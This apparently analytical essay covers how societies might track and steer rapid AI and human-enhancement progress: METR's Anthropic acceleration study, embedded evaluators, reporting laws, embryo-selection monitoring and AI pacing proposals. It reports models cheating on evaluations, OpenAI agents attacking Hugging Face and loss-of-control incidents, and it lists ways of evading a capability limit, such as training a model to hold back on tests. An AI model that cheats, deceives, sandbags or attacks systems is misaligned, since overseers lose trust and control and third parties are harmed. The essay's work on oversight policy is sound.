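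Better voting methods might help with ordinary decisions. In many elections, voters can name only one candidate, so their ballots don't record what they think of the others. Researchers have proposed better systems for decades, but the politicians who would have to adopt them were elected under the old ones and may have little reason to change them.

### Where should a society aim?

In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill asks how to make the future better as well as how to avoid catastrophes such as extinction. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that very good futures are a narrow target. It describes a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people are happy, free and at peace, and nature flourishes. Most people would be delighted with it, but its inhabitants might still be wrong about the rights of digital minds, how many people there should be, what makes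 a life go well, or who should own the stars.

The argument depends on how such mistakes combine. Suppose ten things matter and a society gets 80 per cent of the way on each. If the value of the future is the average of the ten, the society achieves 80 per cent of what was possible. If it is their product, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest, the society achieves only 11 per cent, and a single complete failure would reduce the total to zero. Multiplication makes sense for some pairs, since a huge population is no use if everyone is miserable. It is less obvious that dividing up distant galaxies badly would remove most of the value of a wonderful life on Earth.

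Disturbingly, their definition of value implies that a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of early extinction would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, if that utopia is worth less than half as much as the best future people could realistically achieve. They admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious. Anyone who would refuse that gamble has a reason to doubt that the target is so narrow.

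MacAskill estimates that the future, if humanity survives, will on average be worth 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be worth. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, he concedes that the best argument against his approach is that people may have little ability to raise this figure. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

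He therefore recommends keeping options open. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, a US-led international satellite network, began with an interim agreement and started negotiating a permanent one five years later. Other countries were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

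Williams gives the Corwin Amendment as an example of the opposite approach. Congress passed it in 1861, and it would have permanently barred the federal government from abolishing slavery in the states, but too few states ratified it. Some decisions should be hard to reverse, however. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, and few people would want it to lapse after 19 years if Congress failed to renew it.

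In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes that society aim for a "viatopia", a state from which it is on track for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares this to a teenager getting a good education before choosing a career. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, a wide range of possible futures, and debates that better arguments tend to win. He also wants these arrangements to be hard to overturn, but that would lock in one generation's idea of a good debate.

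One version of viatopia is the "long reflection", which Ord and MacAskill proposed earlier. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, and then take as long as it needed to work out what to do with the future. Hanson objected in 2021 that it would take a very powerful world government to stop anyone from acting before the reflection was over, and that this government might never give up its power. While humanity waited, people could also die of diseases that a bolder society would have cured. And reflection could move people's views further apart, leaving them with no more agreement than they had at the start.

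The philosopher Karl Popper rejected planning toward an ideal society. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he recommended "piecemeal social engineering", which means finding the worst present evils and repairing them one at a time. When a government changes one thing at a time, people can see what each change did, which they can't do if it rebuilds everything at once. Rebuilding everything also requires concentrated power, and powerful planners tend to silence the people who could tell them that the plan isn't working. Popper thought people could agree on evils such as hunger far more easily than on an ideal society.

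However, Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that conservatives, socialists, environmentalists and opponents of abortion each see a different moral catastrophe in the modern world. MacAskill argues against Popper that superintelligence would bring many large problems at once, and that people cannot decide which to solve first without some idea of where they are going.

Popper's method also works only if people can hear from the victims and undo their mistakes. If mistakes can't be undone, a society may need to prevent lock-in before it can safely go back to making repairs. Otherwise, Popper's and MacAskill's approaches are more alike than they seem. A follower of Popper could support most of the improvements on MacAskill's list one by one, and if people are likely to miss the narrow target anyway, it matters a great deal that these improvements are good in themselves.

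### What would more intelligence change?

None of the six conditions is fully met today, and a fast rise in AI would affect them differently from a slow rise in human intelligence. The table gives a rough judgement.

| Condition | Today | Fast rise in AI | Slow rise in human intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard people can revise | Partly met, mainly in free countries | Stronger if AI finds better arguments, weaker if it enforces permanent rules | Perhaps slightly stronger |
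| Information about everyone | Good for many people, poor for animals | Stronger measurement, but perhaps new minds that can't complain | Perhaps slightly stronger |
| A link to the long run | Weak | Better forecasts of a less familiar world | Perhaps slightly stronger |
| Warning in time | Often met for familiar harms, less often for new ones | Much weaker | Little change, except for harms to the enhanced themselves |
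| Independent judges | Weak | Weaker if everyone consults the same few models | Weaker as more people owe their existence to selection |
| Enough agreement | Met for basic needs, often not for remedies | Easier bargaining, but less time for it | Unclear |

As more people are born through embryo selection, it becomes harder to find people who can judge this form of human enhancement without a personal stake. Someone born this way would probably not exist if their parents had not selected among their embryos, so they may find it hard to call the practice a mistake.

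AI could strengthen several of the conditions, but only if people use it for that purpose. MacAskill guesses that society is more likely to rely too little on AI advice than too much. But people like flattery, which suggests that they could also rely on the wrong advice.

Williams wants faster progress, while Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to fear it. The two conflict only if all progress speeds up together. Research into what animals feel, or into which laws would be hard to undo, can speed up without shortening the time people have to react to a new product. Forethought suggests that donors pay for AI to research ethics and long-term strategy as soon as it is good enough, because companies probably won't pay for nearly enough of this research themselves.

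## What should be watched, and who is watching?

People can react to a change in time only if somebody measures it while it is happening. A useful indicator of rising intelligence would change early, resist manipulation, and have an agreed response attached to it. A river gauge upstream of a town meets all three conditions, because its reading rises hours before the water reaches the houses, nobody profits from tampering with it, and the council has already decided at what level to evacuate.

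Few indicators both rise early and are hard to fake. The unemployment rate is hard to fake, but it would rise only after companies had replaced many workers. The share of code written by AI rises early, but a company can inflate it by having AI write code that nobody needs.

In *On the Importance of Monitoring and Directing Progress in AI*, Prediger (2017) argued that governments usually regulate a technology by watching its effects and adjusting the rules, so faster change leaves them less time to learn. He wanted them to track the speed of AI development and, if necessary, delay it "just enough to allow for a more gradual transition". He doubted that anyone could predict progress precisely, because nobody knew how many breakthroughs were still missing. He recommended projecting past trends and preparing for several scenarios instead. Researchers now have much better measurements than in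 2017, but hardly any are tied to an agreement to delay development.

### What AI companies could report

The earliest signs of an intelligence explosion would appear inside the AI companies, which use new models first. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring these companies to report a standard set of indicators to regulators and outside auditors. The table lists the main indicators and some ways each could be misleading.

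| Indicator | Question it helps to answer | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | Is AI taking over its own development? | AI may do the easy work while people still set the pace |
| Pace of progress | Is development speeding up? | Extra chips can look like better research |
| Split of research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers | Could a shortage of people or chips stop the feedback loop? | Companies may classify the same computing differently |
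| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Do people still direct the research? | A manager may approve whatever the AI recommends |
| Internal incidents | Are the safeguards failing? | A company that looks harder will find more |

These indicators are much more useful together. For example, if a company triples its spending on AI researchers, spends nothing extra on experiments and still improves its software much faster, labour can evidently make up for a shortage of chips. Economists need this kind of data to improve their estimates of the returns to research effort.

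Incident reports would also show how much the public doesn't know. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet, but the public shouldn't have to wait for a lawsuit to learn roughly how many incidents there have been.

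### Two public measures

METR, a non-profit organisation in California that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of what AI can do alone. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. It fits a curve to the results to find the task length, measured by how long people take, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR calls this the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

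The measured horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model at 50 per cent, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The longer figure is more relevant if a computer can check the work and discard the failures, and the shorter one is more relevant if someone has to rely on each result.

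The measure also lacks tasks hard enough to distinguish the best models. METR said in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks, and the best models had already reached about that level. A model that could do a month's work might therefore score about the same as one that could do three days' work. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each one.

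Cheating also makes a model's capability harder to measure. Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times, solves it honestly 40 times, cheats to pass 20 times and fails 40 times. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if the testers exclude those attempts. In June 2026 METR got three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted cheating, and did not consider the figures robust. A single number for capability also hides the cheating, which is itself a warning sign.

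The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with saturation by combining the results of many tests. Epoch, a research institute, uses those results to estimate how difficult each test is and how capable each model is. When models get nearly everything right on an old test, newer and harder tests can still separate them. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year.

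This steady trend is useful for comparison, but the index would be slow to reveal an acceleration. If the pace doubled overnight, the best model three months later would be less than 4 points above the old trend, and one unusually good release could produce the same gap. The index also depends on tests with clear answers, so it may not measure judgement about experiments, which AI agents lacked when they tried to write papers for NeurIPS. Epoch can normally test only models that companies have made available.

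### A look inside Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It received test results for unreleased models and data on computing and staff, and it interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

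The researchers were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, mostly as an assistant to people. This is better evidence of a feedback loop than Anthropic's own index of how much research AI does, because it measures the pace of progress as well as AI's share of the work.

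The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

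METR's figure was higher than the acceleration of 1.7 times that Anthropic reported when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR included newer models that the public could not use. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who looked only at released models could have seen a single jump in ability with no lasting change of pace. He also says that the result surprised METR's team, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected research to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. If specialists could be that far off, governments can't expect to notice an acceleration from public information alone.

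Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In an earlier METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. They used early-2025 tools, so the result is weak evidence about today's models, but it is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

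Even a real gain in programming speed may not speed up research by as much. In a discussion of an estimate by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa, one participant said cheaper code let a company test more product ideas, but the company found good ones about as often as before.

Companies also have reasons to judge themselves kindly. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The staff survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and the argument overlooked the chance that research could speed up a lot before AI could do all of it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR saw both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and said the public one "overall understates" the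 acceleration under way.

Readers also have to take much of METR's work on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The second reason is serious, but a regulator could see the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

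Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research, and Ajeya Cotra of METR said it looked as if the company had already crossed it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. A threshold is of limited use if people start discussing whether it has been crossed only after the event. The company and its evaluators could have agreed beforehand on which test results would count as crossing it, and on who would decide.

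### Have the companies let the evaluators in?

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. These tests also reveal little about whether a company's safeguards cover all its internal uses of AI.

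In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By late November Anthropic had partly kept its promise, while OpenAI had started something narrower.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Several evaluators had signed an open letter saying that embedded evaluators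 should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do honest work, but if its relationship with Anthropic goes badly, it could lose other business as well as the evaluation contract.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would notice.
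- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

These are serious investigations by capable organisations, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes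 the programme but says it does not meet Altman's promise. On the terms announced so far, he is right, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would not have normal access.

The right to publish matters as much as access. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may say what it could not check and how any deletions affect its conclusions. OpenAI may not delete a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish anything it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal.

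These terms followed difficult negotiations. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published, although Amodei had promised the opposite. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

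Employees may also be afraid to speak. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's repost of a CNBC report, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, a dispute like this makes other employees less likely to volunteer a warning.

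Chan and colleagues compare embedded auditors to the inspectors whom the American nuclear regulator stations at power plants. Those inspectors have a legal right to be there, and the regulator can order a plant to shut down. AI evaluators need an invitation from the company they are assessing, and METR, for example, can only publish its findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings no weight in their decisions.

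### What governments can see

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested many leading models before release, and its government staff can handle secret information about weapons and hacking. But it depends on agreements with the companies and has no legal power to demand a model. It therefore learns much more about what finished models can do than about how AI is changing the research that produces them.

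Several laws now require reports. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks when the computing used to train a model passes a set amount, and to report serious incidents. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it picks up developments later than an indicator of internal research would.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers must also assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send summaries to the state, normally every three months. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also adopted reporting requirements.

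Chan and colleagues say that existing rules either don't adequately cover a company's use of AI in its own research or don't specify what to measure. California's rules come closest to covering internal use, but they let each company decide how to assess the risk. They define an incident to include events such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. A company whose research suddenly went twice as fast would have no incident to report, even though an early-warning system most needs to detect that change.

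### Who watches human enhancement?

Human enhancement is slower, so governments have more time to measure it, but they have barely started. Monitoring it would require records of which embryos parents chose and why, how accurate the predictions were, and how the children turned out.

| What to record | Who records it now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Use of IVF and genetic testing | National registers, including those in Britain and the United States | Which embryos parents chose for a predicted IQ |
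| Accuracy of the predictors | Mostly the companies that sell them | Routine independent tests before sale |
| Intelligence and health of the children | Nobody, in any systematic way | Nearly everything |

American clinics report their IVF results to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In April 2025 the government dismissed the six-person team that collected this data. Even complete clinic records could miss embryo selection for IQ, because parents can get their embryos' genetic data from the clinic and send it to another company for scoring.

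Britain's fertility regulator has kept a register of treatments since 1991 and allows clinics to test embryos only for serious conditions. Late in 2025 the *Guardian* reported that patients were getting round the limit by requesting their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to an American company. A ban can therefore make a practice harder to count without ending it.

Researchers could test the companies' claims without a huge register by comparing children born from first-choice embryos with children born from second choices. When the highest-scoring embryo fails to implant, parents usually try the next one, and whether an embryo implants is largely a matter of chance. With five embryos per couple and a predictor as good as Nucleus claims, the two groups should differ by about 3 IQ points on average. Researchers would need roughly 400 children in each group for an 80 per cent chance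 of detecting that difference. The study would cost little compared with what parents already spend on IVF, but companies would have to keep the original scores and families would have to agree to take part.

Such a study could not give a complete answer soon. The oldest children selected with polygenic scores are about six, and tests at that age predict adult ability only moderately well. Side effects that appear in middle age would take decades to find. Starting a register late could also leave permanent gaps in the data, because companies may close and their records may be lost.

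The earliest sign of much faster human enhancement would probably come from laboratories, and the one to watch for is a healthy birth from a human egg made from stem cells. This would remove the main obstacle to choosing among hundreds of embryos. Scientists would normally publish the earlier steps, such as those in mice and monkeys. But the Chinese scientist who edited embryos in 2018 entered his trial in a public register only after the pregnancy had begun, and the public learned of the trial and the births at about the same time. The World Health Organization has since set up a register of gene-editing trials, but it can list only trials that someone declares.

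### Do people still have control?

To tell whether society is keeping up, governments would need to track how long it takes to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out, as well as measuring intelligence. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A week's delay is tolerable if the next model is months away, but could be disastrous if agents can copy themselves to other computers in the meantime.

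Evaluators also need to work quickly. During METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, the company made about as much progress as it would have made in 22 weeks at its old pace. If research were ten times as fast as before, a study of the same length would span more than two years of progress at the old pace, and the models it described would be obsolete by publication. Continuous access to a few agreed indicators would then be more useful than an occasional thorough report.

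Concentration of power is harder to put into one number. Governments could record how much of the world's AI computing the largest company owns, and how far its internal models are ahead of publicly available ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows that this gap can be studied, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for it. Armies and ministries could also count how many people must cooperate to carry out an order, since a coup is easier when fewer people can refuse.

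Economic statistics may make people's influence look more secure than it is. Average wages are easy to track, but in a simplified 2024 model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages can keep rising and then collapse as automation nears completion. The number of important decisions that AI makes and no person can reverse would probably change earlier. No government publishes this number, partly because an official who signs whatever the AI recommends is still recorded as the person who decided.

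## What ways of steering have been proposed?

An early warning helps only if someone can slow, stop or redirect what is coming. Proposals range from grants for vaccine research to a world authority that watches everyone. Governments could combine several.

| Proposal | What it acts on | Who would enforce it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective technology first | The order in which inventions arrive | Mainly funders, sometimes regulators | Money, and delay to some useful inventions |
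| Pacing AI | The speed of AI progress | Regulators, perhaps under a treaty | Later benefits and less competition |
| No superintelligence | The most powerful AI systems | Governments that control the supply of chips | Whatever only superintelligence could do |
| Smarter people first | The people who would design superintelligence | The same governments, for decades | A very long wait |
| AI tools for better decisions | How well people foresee dangers and agree | Nobody, though it needs money and willing users | Some help for people with bad aims |
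| Strong global control | Everyone's behaviour | A world authority or a powerful AI | Privacy, and possibly freedom |

### Getting protection first

In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. He doubted that anyone could permanently prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could influence the order in which technologies are invented. In biology, for example, he wanted governments to promote vaccines, sensors and protective gear, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

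Small changes in when technologies arrive can be enough to avoid a period of danger. Suppose a tool for designing deadly viruses is ten years away and a vaccine against most viruses is thirteen years away, leaving the world exposed for three years. If governments brought the vaccine forward by two years and delayed the tool by one, both would arrive in year eleven and the gap would close.

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, those that protect people from it, and those that replace it. For coal power, these might be carbon capture equipment, sea walls and solar panels. Replacements are politically attractive because people keep the benefit they wanted. Governments can do much to promote all three kinds through research grants and subsidies, without waiting for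 a treaty.

It is often hard to tell which inventions are protective. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes von Neumann's 1955 warning that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate "the lions from the lambs". For instance, scientists looking for a way to control mouse populations accidentally made the mousepox virus far deadlier. But many cases are easier, such as masks, ultraviolet lamps and secure software, which protect people and give an attacker almost no help.

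Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, built a programme around these easier cases in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). His "defensive acceleration" would speed up protection against disease, cyberattacks and false information, preferably with tools that don't depend on a central authority. Nobody has to enforce the programme, but it fails if some attack has no affordable defence.

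In 2025 Buterin suggested an emergency brake for AI. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permission every week. Each permission would cover every chip in the world, so the bodies could not exempt anyone from a shutdown. He hoped the brake could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Any one of the three bodies could also halt most of the world's AI by refusing to sign.

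### Would anyone pay for enough safety?

Nielsen fears that people will discover "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that are cheap to follow and would let a small group with ordinary resources cause a catastrophe. If a defence against a recipe is possible, the outcome depends on whether the defence or the recipe is found first. If no defence is possible, the only protection may be to avoid the science that leads to the recipe. He expects superintelligence to speed up the discovery of such recipes, whether or not it obeys people.

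He admits he is relying on intuition. Anyone who could describe a working recipe would be wise not to publish it, and finding a recipe that people can already describe wouldn't take superhuman intelligence. This explains the lack of detailed evidence, but doubters still have little to examine.

Nielsen also takes the case for optimism seriously, because violence has fallen and life has become safer over the last four centuries, even as technology has given individuals more power. He concludes that societies can supply safety, as they do other goods, but can also supply too little of it. Companies sell safety that customers will pay for, such as better brakes, but markets may not supply safety that mostly protects other people, and companies may even oppose it.

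Suppose ultraviolet lamps would cost a restaurant $2,000 a year. They would attract $500 worth of extra business and prevent $5,000 worth of illness among people the diners would otherwise infect. Society would gain $3,500 overall, but the owner would lose $1,500, so the owner won't buy them. A government could fix this with a subsidy, though voters rarely reward anyone for preventing an epidemic.

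Nielsen wants to speed up safety and new abilities together, which he calls "coceleration". For AI, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments support safety research and neglected medical uses with tax incentives, prizes, computing power and advance promises to buy the results. These measures would help defences catch up, but if AI progress became ten times faster, they would probably not be enough without some limit on its pace.

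### Pacing AI

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, urged the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They argued that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They wanted the option of slowing down together, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

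The letter's signatories disagreed about what to do. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred planning to panicking. The letter is therefore better evidence that AI researchers are worried than that they know how to respond.

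Chan and colleagues list several possible tools:

- safety requirements that a company must meet before it expands its automated research
- a limit on how much capabilities may rise in a given period
- a way to pause particular research jobs in a data centre
- isolated networks for risky tests
- methods for checking that companies and countries keep an agreement

Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, recommend starting with preparations that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated, such as developing a reliable way to inspect data centres. Stopping the work inside data centres would do far more harm in that case, because slowing AI, they warn, could delay cures for diseases and the arrival of abundant robotic labour.

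Two months after the letter, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for an actual slowdown. He proposed three steps, which countries and companies could take in a different order:

1. AI companies give independent evaluators lasting access to their work.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
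3. Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian countries, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do cheat and deceive, so he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. That seems plausible for faults researchers can observe in today's models, but less so for faults that appear only in much more capable ones.

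### What would a speed limit do?

Suppose a law limits progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index to its recent rate of about 15 points a year. If the best model scores 170 when the law takes effect, the ceiling on scores starts at 173, which allows 3 points for measurement error, and rises by 1.25 points a month. No company may use a model that scores above the ceiling, even for its own research.

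The table shows when the limit would start to bind at different speeds. The last column shows how long a company would have to keep a model unused if it ignored the limit during development and finished the model after a year.

| Pace of development | Points a year | Limit starts to bind | Wait for a model finished after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 15 | Never | None |
| 1.5 times as fast | 22.5 | After about 5 months | Nearly 4 months |
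| Twice as fast | 30 | After about 2.5 months | Nearly 10 months |
| Ten times as fast | 150 | After about 8 days | Nearly 9 years |

The limit would not affect ordinary progress and would take effect quickly in an intelligence explosion. But the faster the underlying progress, the more a company would gain by breaking the limit. A company might wait four months to use its best model, but hardly any would wait nine years. The regulator would therefore need to stop such models at the training stage.

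Companies could also evade the limit without openly breaking it:

- They could make a model look weaker by testing it without its best tools or training it to hold back.
- They could run ten times as many copies of a permitted model, since the index measures how capable a model is and ignores how many copies are working.
- They could improve abilities that the index measures badly, such as choosing good experiments.
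- They could split the work among several specialised models, each with a modest overall score.
- They could move the research to a country without the limit.

People could disagree even about what "today's rate" is. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, so a limit based on the recent period could allow progress about twice as fast as one based on the earlier period.

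A cap on the computing power used for training would be easier to check, because large data centres are hard to hide. But if software efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, after a year a company could get about six times as much from the same computing power. The regulator would have to keep lowering the cap, and would need to know how fast the software was improving.

### A compulsory wait

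In November 2026, Amodei proposed a different kind of speed limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), as one of five principles for a law. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he suggested 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait, during which it could still use the model for safety and security research once it had judged the model safe for internal use.

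This rule makes each turn of the feedback loop longer. If training takes three months and nothing else causes delay, a company can complete four rounds of improvement a year. The wait would reduce that number as follows:

| Wait after training | Rounds a year |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 |
| 14 days | 3.5 |
| 60 days | 2.4 |
| 90 days | 2.0 |

A regulator can enforce a wait between rounds of AI improvement without an agreed, precise measure of intelligence, and the wait gives researchers time to study each new model. But it doesn't limit how much a model improves in each round, and older models can continue doing research in the meantime. If the rule covered only large improvements, a company could avoid the wait by making many small ones.

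Andrew Yoon of the AI safety group CivAI called the proposed waits "too fast" and said that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He is probably right about a 14-day wait, but the longer waits could matter a good deal, especially if a regulator extended them when a model showed a sudden jump in ability. Amodei's other principles would also allow authorities to block the training or use of a model that failed safety standards.

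Those powers depend on knowing which models are dangerous. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell which ones are. Official approval might then reassure the public while companies carried on as before. A regulator could respond by requiring developers to prove that a model is safe, so that uncertainty about the model would be a reason to delay it.

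### Who would set the pace?

In an earlier essay, Amodei argued that if democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. His later plan tries to avoid this by combining a slowdown with restrictions on chip exports to China. But the size of a country's lead limits how much time it can gain this way. Suppose the United States is a year ahead of China and halves its pace while China keeps its own. After two years, the United States will have made one year's progress and China will have caught up. The slowdown will have gained one year, and any further delay would need China's agreement.

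Neither government welcomed the plan at first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down, and that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

Pacing could also protect the companies already ahead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would keep new competitors out. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the large AI companies' request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition can make AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should regulate itself when Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

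A public regulator could address much of this criticism by applying its rules only to the most capable models, which would exempt small companies until they caught up. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could still abuse its powers by slowing every company except a favoured one. Published rules and a right to appeal in court would make that harder.

Amodei agrees that governments should make the rules, and promised to campaign for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI replied that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Companies' motives are a good reason not to let them write the details of a speed limit, though one could work whatever those motives are.

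### Stopping before superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, think that pacing would only postpone disaster. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. They want an international treaty to halt its development. The institute has published a draft, which works roughly as follows:

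1. The United States and China lead a group of countries that ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4.
2. Anyone with more than about 16 advanced AI chips has to keep them where inspectors can monitor them.
3. Governments restrict research that would make superintelligence easier to build.
4. Members put pressure on countries that refuse to comply, and are prepared to use force as a last resort.

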